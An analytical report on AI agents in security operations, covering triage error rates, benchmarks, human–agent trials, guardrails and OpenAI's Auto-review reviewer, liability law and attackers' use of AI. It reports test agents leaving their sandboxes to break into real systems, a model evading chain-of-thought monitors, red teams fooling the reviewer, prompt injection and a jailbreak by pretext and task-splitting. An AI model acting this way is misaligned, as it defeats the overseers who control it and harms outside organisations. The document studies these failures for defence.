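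An agent now triages the alerts before anyone reads them. It closes 95% of the false alarms and wrongly closes 5% of the real ones, which leaves about 50 false alarms and 9 real alerts. If each takes ten minutes to check, the daily work falls from 168 hours to about 10, and the company needs one or two analysts on eight-hour shifts instead of 21. Roughly one in six of the remaining alerts is real, up from one in a hundred, so analysts have more reason to take each one seriously.

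However, about once every two days the agent fails to forward a real alert, so nobody sees it. The detection rules miss one malicious event every ten days, so the agent misses five times as many. Some of these misses won't matter, because one attack usually sets off several alerts and the agent may forward the others.

A fair comparison has to allow for analysts' mistakes. A tired team with 1,010 alerts to read might catch 90% of the real ones, or about 8.9 a day. With the agent, the team sees only 9.4 real alerts a day on average, so it has to recognise 95% of them to do as well. A team with 59 alerts to read can probably manage that, but it may not if the company has used the agent as a reason to lay off most of its analysts.

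*SIR-Bench* (2026) provides measured rates to replace the invented ones. It tested an investigating agent on 475 real attacks and 319 harmless cases. The agent missed 14 of the attacks (2.9%) and wrongly flagged 85 of the harmless cases (26.6%). In the illustrative company, those rates would leave about 266 false alarms and 9.6 real alerts a day. This agent is more cautious than the invented one and saves less work, but it would still remove about three quarters of the false alarms.

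The paper compares the agent with human analysts, who typically recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges are estimates from operational data, where analysts work under time pressure, and not results on the same cases, so they are weak evidence that the agent beats people. The agent's performance varied by type of attack. On brute-force cases, where an attacker tries many passwords, it caught 99.3% of the attacks but dismissed only 61% of the false alarms.

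Cisco reports that an agent called Instant Attack Verification triaged 179 incidents over a week at Cisco's Amsterdam conference in February 2026. It dismissed 176 as false positives and passed three to analysts. Two of the three involved the same address attacking the same security cameras. Yannis Steiakogiannakis, an engineer at Cisco, calls the dismissals correct but doesn't explain how anyone checked them. He also writes that "the human still makes the final call". But the time saving he describes comes from analysts reading three reports instead of investigating 179 incidents, so if nobody looked at the other 176, the agent made the final call on those.

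He is more candid about the agent's writing, which showed "occasional narrative inflation". In one report, the agent suggested that data might have been stolen, although the evidence showed only attempts to get into the cameras.

Agreement with analysts is a poor test of an agent when nearly every alert is false. A program that dismissed all 179 incidents without reading them would have matched the published verdicts 98% of the time. Prerna Dass, who works on the product at Cisco, recognises the problem and gives most weight to false negatives, the real threats an agent dismisses, but she gives no measured rate for them in her post.

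Such a rate is hard to measure. If the illustrative company rechecked a random 5% of the alerts its agent had closed, someone would read about 48 alerts a day and find a wrongly closed one about every 40 days. Planting simulated attacks is quicker, but it works only if they resemble real ones.

Another approach is to make alerts harder to dismiss. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another argues against it in a separate context, and a third rules on the evidence or asks for more. The system requires stronger evidence before it dismisses an alert. The researchers tested designs on replayed company data and report a substantial improvement in triage. The extra rounds take time and computing, but a missed intruder can easily do more harm than the delay.

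### How good are the models at investigating?

On 2 December 2026 Cisco released Sec-ACE, a public test of AI agents on attack, defence and repair. Each of its 1,294 tasks gives an agent a goal and an isolated workspace with files, code or running services (Yang and Karbasi, 2026). The agent picks its tools and works until it submits an answer, gives up or reaches its resource limit. Cisco used the test to compare 28 models.

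| Type of task | Size | How Cisco grades it | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 850 tasks | Agent finds a hidden text | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Attacks on live vulnerable systems | 229 tasks | Hidden text or completed goal | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigation of intrusions | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Answer key | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repair of real flaws | 178 tasks | AI judge reviews the patch | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

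The scores run to 10 November, according to 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026). For repairs, Cisco also reports whether a known attack still works and whether the patch passes the project's hidden tests, where such checks exist. These results deserve more trust than an AI judge's assessment, because many plausible patches failed closer inspection in earlier studies.

The investigation tasks are closest to the case of the clerk's login. In these tasks, agents examine records from Windows computers, reconstruct what an intruder did and analyse phishing campaigns. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) reports that even the best score on hunting for threats in Windows records was only 64.3%. More than a third of the answers were therefore wrong, which is a good reason to have an analyst check an agent's report before acting on it. Claude Opus 5.5's overall lead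 is less certain than scores given to a decimal place suggest, because with 325 questions, chance alone could move a score by four or five points either way.

Seven of the eight best investigation scores went to models with no results on the attack tasks. For most of the models without attack results, the provider refused such tasks or doesn't offer the model for them. The overlap probably arises because the companies with the strongest general models are also among the strictest, rather than because refusing to attack makes a model better at defence. Because most of the best defenders have no attack results, Sec-ACE can't show how closely skill in attack and skill in defence go together.

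More expensive models did not reliably solve more capture-the-flag puzzles. The average cost per puzzle ranged from 6 cents to $3.84, and the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4%, more than any of the three most expensive models. If an alert cost as much as a puzzle, the illustrative company would pay between about $60 and nearly $3,900 a day for triage, depending on the model.

Sec-ACE is the best public comparison of models for this work, and Cisco deserves some credit for publishing results in which its partner OpenAI doesn't lead on defence. But Sec-ACE scores agents against an answer key, so it can assess only what they conclude about an intrusion, not whether they should have taken an action such as locking the clerk's account at 2.50 in the morning.

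### Trials with analysts

Two trials measured what happens when people work with an agent. Neither was independent of the company that sells it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, and Dropzone AI, which makes agents for security operations centres, ran a study with 148 participants (Dropzone AI, 2025). The Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025) reports that participants with the agent finished investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate than those without it. If "faster" means that much less time, a 30-minute investigation would take about 12 to 17 minutes with the agent.

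Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) notes that the investigations were simulated and began with alerts already escalated for a person to confirm. The participants therefore didn't have to find 10 real alerts among 1,000 false ones. The study is decent evidence that an agent helps with investigation, but it doesn't measure how many attacks would be missed in triage.

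*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, compared analysts who checked suspicious emails with and without Microsoft's own agent, which sorted the queue and explained its verdicts. Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

Random assignment makes this a stronger design than a vendor's case study, but both figures need careful interpretation. Emails per minute can improve a great deal if the agent only moves the malicious ones to the top of the queue. That helps, especially if a team can't get through its whole queue, but it isn't better judgement. The 77% must be a relative gain. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, the analysts without the agent got at most 56% right, so they had a lot of room to improve.

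Bono also found that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts, and that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. This is reassuring about harmless emails wrongly flagged as malicious. But the more serious error in triage is to mark a real attack as harmless, and analysts who give more of their attention to emails flagged as malicious have less left for the ones marked harmless, where missed attacks would be.

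In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners' views, analysts ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater risk than invented answers. Only a minority would trust a model to make decisions alone, yet many were willing to adopt the technology because of competitive pressure. Employers may be more confident. Mitra, in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, cites research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 56% of organisations believed they could have a fully autonomous security operations centre within three years.

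At the Las Vegas conference, an experienced Cisco analyst checked the work of newcomers who used agents to handle more advanced cases. The analyst found that the agents gathered evidence well and produced accounts "remarkably close" to what had happened. Someone still had to know enough to notice when an account was wrong, and newcomers may not learn to do this if agents handle their early cases.

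### When the response is wrong

A mistaken containment step can stop other people from working, which is more disruptive than wasting an analyst's time with a mistaken report. If the agent in the illustrative company locked the account behind every alert it considered real, five of every six locked accounts would belong to innocent staff. At the rates in SIR-Bench, the share would be 96%.

A false alarm at the Las Vegas conference is a small example of the harm a hasty block could do. A firewall reported that an internal device had tried to download a well-known attack kit. The device was an attendee's iPhone fetching a podcast, and part of the web address happened to match an old detection rule. Other attendees' devices had set off the same rule. The podcast came through Cloudflare, whose addresses many unrelated websites share, so an automatic block on the Cloudflare address could have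 cut the conference off from those sites too. The agents helped here, since Cisco's product and the engineers' own tool both identified the alarm as false, and people then confirmed this by hand.

Attackers can also trigger a response on purpose. If five wrong passwords lock an account, anybody who knows the staff's usernames can lock out the whole warehouse on its busiest day. Attackers write some of the material that a security agent reads, such as emails and web addresses, so they can try to make it take a harmful action or skip a necessary one. This is one reason Dass recommends requiring human approval for high-impact actions. There seems to be no public account of a security agent causing a serious outage with a wrong response, but companies have so far given agents few chances to cause one.

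How much disruption an action could cause matters more than whether a machine takes it. If the alert is false, ending the clerk's session and requiring a second proof of identity delays her by a minute, while disconnecting the server that takes orders could cost the wholesaler a day's sales. An agent can therefore reasonably end the session without approval at a confidence level that would be far too low for disconnecting the server.

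### How fast is machine speed?

DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software business, told Reuters that companies can no longer work "at human scale" and need "machine scale". The published times support his claim when it comes to investigating incidents. An analyst who used the engineers' agent in Las Vegas had the full context of an incident within about five minutes. In Amsterdam, each report took minutes. Oppenheimer reports in *From Live Event Telemetry to Action* that automation saved analysts more than nine hours at the RSAC security conference in 2026. All these figures come from Cisco or Splunk, and the five-minute figure is from a single incident chosen for a demonstration.

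None of them measures the time between an alert and the intruder losing access. Lialias reports that Autodesk, the design software company, used Splunk's tools to cut one response measure to under 30 minutes, but the example concerns the reliability of Autodesk's applications, not attacks. Regalado's claim that an agent explains malicious scripts "in seconds instead of hours" is also about analysis.

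The five-minute incident shows that people still need time to act after an agent reaches a conclusion. An attendee's device had contacted polyfill.io, a web domain that attackers had taken over in 2024. The agent concluded that the network team should block the domain. A senior analyst who didn't know about the agent's work had reached the same conclusion and sent the network team a request. Cisco doesn't say how long the team took to act on it.

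In the wholesaler's case, the agent's report on the clerk's account might be ready at 2.52, five minutes after the login. The analyst on call wakes up, reads it and approves the lock at 3.30. Letting the agent end the session without waiting for approval would shorten the intrusion by 38 minutes, while making the agent ten times as fast would shorten it by four and a half.

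## What keeps a defending agent within its limits?

If the wholesaler lets its agent end the clerk's session without waiting for an analyst, it has to be confident that the agent will do that and nothing worse. Mitchell reported that Hintz's answer in Las Vegas was guardrails that the company trusts. Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco’s Jeetu Patel*, reports that in November Patel described a "tools access paradox". Agents are of little use without access to a company's tools, but a company that doesn't trust them won't give them that access.

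Both men are right about how companies behave. But a company that trusts a weak guardrail will give its agents more access and suffer more damage when the guardrail fails. Companies therefore need to know how often guardrails fail.

### Two kinds of guardrail

Hintz divided guardrails into model-based and deterministic ones. A model-based guardrail depends on an AI model's trained behaviour or judgement. He called these "non-deterministic" because a model can respond differently to the same input. A deterministic guardrail is a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides.

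Suppose the agent investigating the clerk's login discovers that the intruder copied the 300 contracts to a rented server abroad. The agent might try to protect the contracts by breaking into that server and deleting the copies. This would probably be a crime, and the server might belong to another victim. A model trained to stay within its employer's systems should instead give the server's address to an analyst. This training is a model-based guardrail. The company can also set its firewall so that the agent's machine can connect only to the company's own systems. This deterministic guardrail blocks the connection even if the model tries to attack the server.

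The firewall rule can't determine whether an action is sensible. The agent needs permission to lock accounts so that it can lock out an intruder, but the same permission lets it lock out everyone at the warehouse. Somebody or something has to weigh the evidence against each account. Ordinary software can still limit the damage from a bad decision, for example by preventing the agent from locking more than three accounts an hour.

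Training cannot guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits. According to Reframed, Hintz said that a human engineer stuck on a task would think twice before looking for a way around the restrictions, and that models have to learn to do the same. The guardrails in Cisco's Foundry specification "assume the model will, at some point, try to do the wrong thing", so they constrain the systems the model runs on instead of relying on its instructions. For the invoicing software, that would mean running the Validator on a network where it can reach only the private copy, which would be a much stronger safeguard than instructing it to attack only that copy.

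### What 99% would mean

In Reframed's account, Hintz said that model-based guardrails are 98 or 99% effective and that deterministic ones limit the damage when something still goes wrong. The figure is in the reporter's words, not in a quotation, and Mitchell's account of the same conversation doesn't include it. It is also unclear what Hintz was counting. The simplest reading is that the guardrails stop an agent 98 or 99 times out of every 100 that it is about to do something it shouldn't.

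On that reading, 1,000 risky actions would produce about 10 failures, or 20 if the guardrail is 98% effective. If a deterministic layer then stops 95% of whatever gets past the model, the 10 failures fall to an average of 0.5, or one for every 2,000 risky actions. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 risky actions falls from near certainty to about 39%. That risk may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a locked account, but not if a hospital could be left without its patient records.

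The calculation assumes that the second layer works as well on the model's failures as it does on forbidden actions in general:

harmful actions = risky actions × P(model fails) × P(second layer fails, given that the model has failed)

The last term can be much larger than 5%. A sandbox might stop 95% of a broad sample of forbidden actions, most of which involve reaching an outside network. A well-trained model rarely tries anything so obvious. Most of its remaining mistakes involve misusing access it legitimately has, such as locking the wrong account, and the sandbox may stop only half of those. Then 5 harmful actions would get through in every 1,000, ten times the first estimate.

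One mistake by a person can also defeat both layers. If an engineer accidentally connects a test to the internet while the agent's instructions describe a closed simulation, the network control is missing and the model has no obvious reason to be cautious. Several of the incidents described below began this way.

The figure is also less reassuring because attackers can try repeatedly. If an attacker sends the agent a hundred different malicious emails, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the guardrail, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get through.

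### How Auto-review works

OpenAI tried having people approve each risky action, but this worked poorly. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands on the local machine. It needs permission for anything else, and many of its requests are trivial. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* how users at OpenAI and elsewhere responded to these interruptions. Some switched to a mode with no sandbox, and some approved commands without understanding them because they were tired or lacked the expertise. Others wrote standing permissions that were far too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command that began with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

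OpenAI's staff know more about agents than nearly anyone, so a school's IT department is unlikely to review an agent's requests more carefully than they do. This is the best argument for replacing the human approver, at least for routine requests.

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a second agent decide whether the main agent may act outside its sandbox. The reviewer receives a condensed record of the session and the exact action proposed. It considers the user's request, the security policy and the harm the action could do, then approves or refuses and gives a reason. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex instructs the main agent after a refusal not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a safer method or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn.

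In the clerk's case, the agent might ask to upload a suspicious file to an outside scanning service. If the file contains customers' contract details, the reviewer should refuse. The agent could then compute the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that identifies the file without revealing its contents, and ask to send only the fingerprint.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The main agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user had three interruptions instead of 720.

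To measure the reviewer's mistakes, the researchers mostly used artificial cases, since dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work.

| Type of dangerous action | Share the reviewer refused |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as sending out data, weakening security or making irreversible changes | 90.3% |
| Actions caused by prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), three severe types | 99.3% |
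| Actions caused by prompt injection, all types | 90.2% |

In a separate test of harder cases, the reviewer objected to at least one action in 96.1% of runs. The researchers say that most of the prompt injections it missed were not serious, and that team members often agreed with its decision.

The result for overeager actions matters most for a defending agent, which has real powers and a strong push to finish its task. The reviewer let through about one such action in ten. If all seven refusals in the illustration were correct and the reviewer missed the same share in real work, roughly 0.75 dangerous actions would get through for every 10,000 actions. That is very few for one engineer, but a company whose agents took a million actions a day would have about 75 dangerous actions get through daily.

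OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. This is good evidence that it rarely gets in the way, but users' approvals are a poor test of whether its own are correct, because OpenAI says some users approved things without understanding them. In Reframed's account of the Las Vegas conversation, Hintz said that OpenAI trained the reviewer on what engineers had approved and rejected. If some of those approvals were careless, the reviewer may have learned to approve similar requests, although the written policy and the tests on dangerous actions should reduce that risk.

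OpenAI acknowledges other limits of the reviewer. Its red teams misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer doesn't check actions that the sandbox already allows, even harmful ones, and it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The documentation describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee".

The sandbox's protection depends on the reviewer. The agent must ask to act outside the sandbox, but if the reviewer wrongly approves an action, the sandbox no longer blocks it. A company that wants a separate second layer needs some limits that the reviewer cannot lift, such as a firewall rule that only a person can change.

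### Agents that question other agents

Grieco applies the same idea more broadly, advising that agents check one another's output. According to Mitchell, he described this scepticism as a further security control. In the wholesaler's case, a second agent could try to show that the clerk's login was innocent before the first agent locked the account. The second agent should check the staff calendar and login records itself, because if it reads only the first agent's summary, it will probably repeat any mistake in it.

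There is decent evidence that one model can find errors in the work of a closely related one. OpenAI reports that its automated code reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. OpenAI argues that checking can take less computation than writing, because the writer has to search widely for a correct solution, while the reviewer needs to find only one error.

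However, models with similar training may share mistakes. If two models misread the same forged log entry, their agreement creates false confidence. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, raises this objection to Auto-review, whose reviewer belongs to the same family of models as the agent it supervises. He cites GitHub data suggesting that AI reviewers make fewer comments on code from the same company's product. That could be because the code has fewer errors, so the data don't prove that the reviewers miss more. But the objection is consistent with Echo's experiment, in which three different models found mostly different flaws.

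A reviewer model from a different company would probably make fewer of the same mistakes as the main agent, but it would require sending records of the work to a second company and might be slower. Vaughan says the existing reviewer decides in under a second and has a detailed view of what the agent has been doing. A reasonable compromise would be to use the built-in reviewer for routine requests and another company's model for actions that could stop the business.

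Supervision may also become harder as models improve. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable general model when it was released in September. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools. The company's own monitors also read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors while carrying out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes succeeded.

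OpenAI points out that Astra did this mostly when told to, and that it broke rules less often than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model is also harder to monitor. Tests that record what the model did to the systems around it avoid this problem.

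### When test agents reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that agents in security tests had entered real systems outside the test. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

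OpenAI's technical report adds that the models involved did not have Auto-review or the other protections that customers get, so the incident is not evidence that Auto-review fails. It shows what capable agents may do when their limits are weak and the task rewards persistence.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means training models to behave as their makers intend. The behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, so better monitoring might have prevented the breach. The company suspended parts of its training and announced new security procedures, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

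By October OpenAI had built offline environments for training and testing its models, and had used its strongest models to attack those environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists several kinds of weakness that the models found, including some in hardened virtual machines. A deterministic guardrail is meant to hold whatever the model decides, but it can fail if the model finds a flaw in the software that enforces it. Many sandboxes depend on the Linux kernel, where OpenAI's agents confirmed 948 ways to gain root access that autumn. A company that installs kernel updates late therefore also weakens the limits on its agents.

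Other incidents happened at outside organisations that test models for their makers. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, models went beyond the scope of a test in 19 recorded events. OpenAI (2026) says two of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but had not told them exactly how they could use it, which it considers a possible cause. Its security monitoring detected unusual activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

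The other tester was Irregular, a security company. Its test was supposed to have no internet connection, and the models were told this, but the environment was connected by mistake. An OpenAI model then broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. In response to both cases, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers.

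Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three similar incidents in Irregular's environment. In these incidents, models entered the systems of three outside organisations. The incidents involved six runs, according to TechSpot, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in the UK institute's tests.

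TechSpot reports that Anthropic called its three incidents a "failure of operational security" and accepted that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In a later assessment, which covered a fourth incident, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal this. The company gave the evaluator METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

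Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

These incidents all happened in tests designed to encourage hacking, often with protections switched off, so they don't show how often a defending agent in a normal company would leave its limits. But companies also use agents for red teaming, which is much the same task. A wholesaler that asks an agent to attack its own network should check for itself that the agent can't reach its suppliers' networks, rather than rely on instructions that forbid it.

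### How GPT-6 Cyber learned to stay in scope

Before the new model came out, the UK institute had found that every model it tested sometimes took out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden actions to complete a security task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

OpenAI tried to reduce this through training. Eric Wallace, a researcher at the company, told reporters that the training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The aim was to make the model follow instructions about which systems it may touch. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI has also worked to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require.

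OpenAI tested the result with ExploitGym Honeypot. A honeypot is a decoy that looks easy to attack. OpenAI gives the model a hard task and deliberately leaves the services around it poorly protected. A run counts as a violation if the model attacks any of these services. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both rates come from runs without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds when it deploys a model. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed no violations.

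This is a big improvement, and 99.93% of runs in scope is much better than the 98 or 99% that Hintz reportedly gave in June. But a test can find no violations even when some risk remains. If OpenAI had seen none in 3,000 runs, for example, the true violation rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000.

The more serious doubt is whether the result applies to other situations. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident both to train GPT-6 Cyber and to design the test, so the model was tested on something similar to its training. Results for the general-purpose models differ greatly between tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, almost four times the UK institute's figure for out-of-scope or forbidden actions. It found that Astra, on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, never did. Yet Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against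 Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent findings that OpenAI left out of its launch announcement. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) Socket has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such attacks, but the title alone is a good reason not to treat Astra's 0% as a general result.

OpenAI also uses other controls besides training. Only approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, and Riley reports that by default their API requests must come from approved networks, which is a deterministic limit. OpenAI has also added stricter identity checks and more monitoring, Johnson writes. An independent test of GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, with the number of runs stated, would be more informative about the model than another result from ExploitGym Honeypot.

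### Who answers for an agent's mistake?

The wholesaler's agent could pass every guardrail and still lock out the warehouse on its busiest day, or damage a customer's system while chasing the intruder. Reframed calls accountability the main unsolved problem with such agents and says that most organisations have not decided who is responsible for the outcome. For its Foundry specification, Cisco says that "responsibility for implementation, oversight, and final decision-making remains with the user". This is fair for a free blueprint that each user builds for itself, but it would be harder to accept from a company selling a finished agent.

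California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The customer with the damaged system could therefore sue the wholesaler, the maker of the agent or both. Either company could still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so a court would have to decide how to divide the blame.

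In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so its maker can be liable for harm caused by a defect even without proof of negligence. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or the loss of private data. The wholesaler couldn't use it to recover a day's lost sales. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, and software contracts commonly limit what the vendor must pay.

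Under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, senior managers in sectors such as energy, transport and health must approve their organisation's security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. They can't pass this duty to an agent or to the engineer who installed it, and they can be liable if the organisation breaks these rules.

Whoever ends up responsible will need to know what the agent did, which rule allowed it, who wrote the rule and what any reviewing model decided. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review sessions by default in a folder on the user's machine. A company that expects to need them after an accident should copy them to a system that the agent can't change.

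## Do AI agents help defenders more than attackers?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI agents to find flaws. A criminal with OpenAI's pipeline for the Linux kernel, for example, could keep the 948 attacks and discard the patches. The advantage therefore depends on who searches first and how quickly defenders install the fixes. On the evidence so far, agents help defenders more than attackers at companies that write their own software and can update it quickly. Organisations with old, unsupported software are worse off, because nobody will patch the flaws that agents find in it.

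### Where defenders start ahead

The vendor of the invoicing software can scan each new version before selling it. If the scan catches the missing check on PDF downloads, no customer runs the faulty version, so there is no patch for the five hundred businesses to install or for attackers to study. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many companies with early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model use it to scan software before release. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic.

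The usual objection is that a defender has to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose the invoicing software contains 100 flaws that current models could find. The vendor's scan finds 60, about the share that the best set-up found in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, and the vendor fixes them all. If an attacker's scan would have found a random 60 of the original 100, it will find about 24 of the 40 that remain. An attacker using the same model as the vendor would probably find fewer, because repeated runs turn up many of the same flaws, but a single flaw may be enough to copy every invoice.

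That calculation is too pessimistic when an attack needs more than one flaw. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 skipped a safety check on a number, which let an attacker read and overwrite memory. But V8 confines that memory to a sandbox, so an attacker needed a second flaw to get out, which the model also found. If defenders have fixed 60% of flaws at random, any one flaw has a 40% chance of remaining, but two particular flaws have only a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of both remaining. Dividing a network also helps because an intruder has to get through several barriers. An agent that can chain flaws together weakens this protection but does not remove it.

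Defenders also know more about their own software. The vendor has the source code, the tests and developers who know what the software must never do, such as show one customer another's invoices. An attacker who buys a copy may get only the compiled program, which is much harder to read. This advantage is much smaller for open-source software, since attackers can read the code too, and models are reducing it for other software. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists testing compiled programs among the jobs Anthropic expected Mythos to do. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. CERT Polska doesn't make that equipment, and a criminal group could have searched it in much the same way.

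Agents also make published patches more useful to attackers. TrendAI, a security company on OpenAI's partner list, uses OpenAI's models to read patch diffs, the line-by-line differences between software before and after a patch, to help customers sooner. An attacker can have a model read the same diffs and write an exploit. As agents fix more open-source software, attackers have more diffs to work from. For the projects it helps, OpenAI's latest count is 1,885 issues and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers have accepted. The acceptance rate has risen from 54% in August to 69%, a good sign for the quality of the patches.

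Such clues should become rarer over time. The first scans of old code turn up decades of mistakes, and vendors then publish years' worth of patches in a few months. Once they have cleared the backlog and scan every version before release, they should have fewer patches to publish. That would explain two Anthropic views that seem to conflict. In a draft blog post that became public by accident, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company warned of models that exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". In June it hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

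### What attackers have done with AI

Hintz also argued that AI providers can spot malicious users and cut them off. The best-documented case partly supports him. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding agent Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers told the model that it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each operation. The model sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work. Over ten days Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the organisations affected, but the attackers had already got into a few of them.

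A month earlier, Anthropic had described a smaller operation in which one criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. An operation of that size would once have needed several skilled people.

Anthropic could stop both operations because the attackers used its service. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malicious software that used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen, to write commands and then ran them on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The software reached Qwen through Hugging Face, which could have refused the requests. If the attackers had run the model on their own machines, no provider could have cut them off. Attacks with open-weight models are also the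 least likely to appear in providers' threat reports, so those reports probably understate how much attackers use AI.

Cisco's *Shields up* (2026), a guide for customers dated two days before the Las Vegas conversation, gives three more examples. Proofpoint suspected a criminal group of using a model to write scripts. Cisco identified VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling hacked computers, whose code showed signs that a model had helped write it. Mandiant reported that attackers may have used AI to fake a video of a company's chief executive. Cisco is right to use the words "suspected", "likely" and "potential" in its descriptions, because it is hard to prove from a script or a video that AI made it. Cisco presents all three examples as typical of what attackers could do before Mythos and GPT-5.5.

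In these cases, AI made familiar kinds of attack easier and let a few people attack many targets. The cases don't show criminals using newly discovered flaws on the scale that defenders now find them.

The forecasts are much more alarming. Cisco expects that if frontier models become widely available, some attacks will require less skill and more people will be able to carry them out. It also predicts that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it will shrink to "minutes or seconds". The Cloud Security Alliance and two other security groups concluded in a report that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast a divide by 2027 between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't, which is close to Grieco's main worry.

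Cisco sells defences against the attacks it predicts, so its forecast needs independent support. Britain's AI Security Institute provides some. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. This is evidence of what a model can do in a test, but criminals may lack the access, money or patience to do the same.

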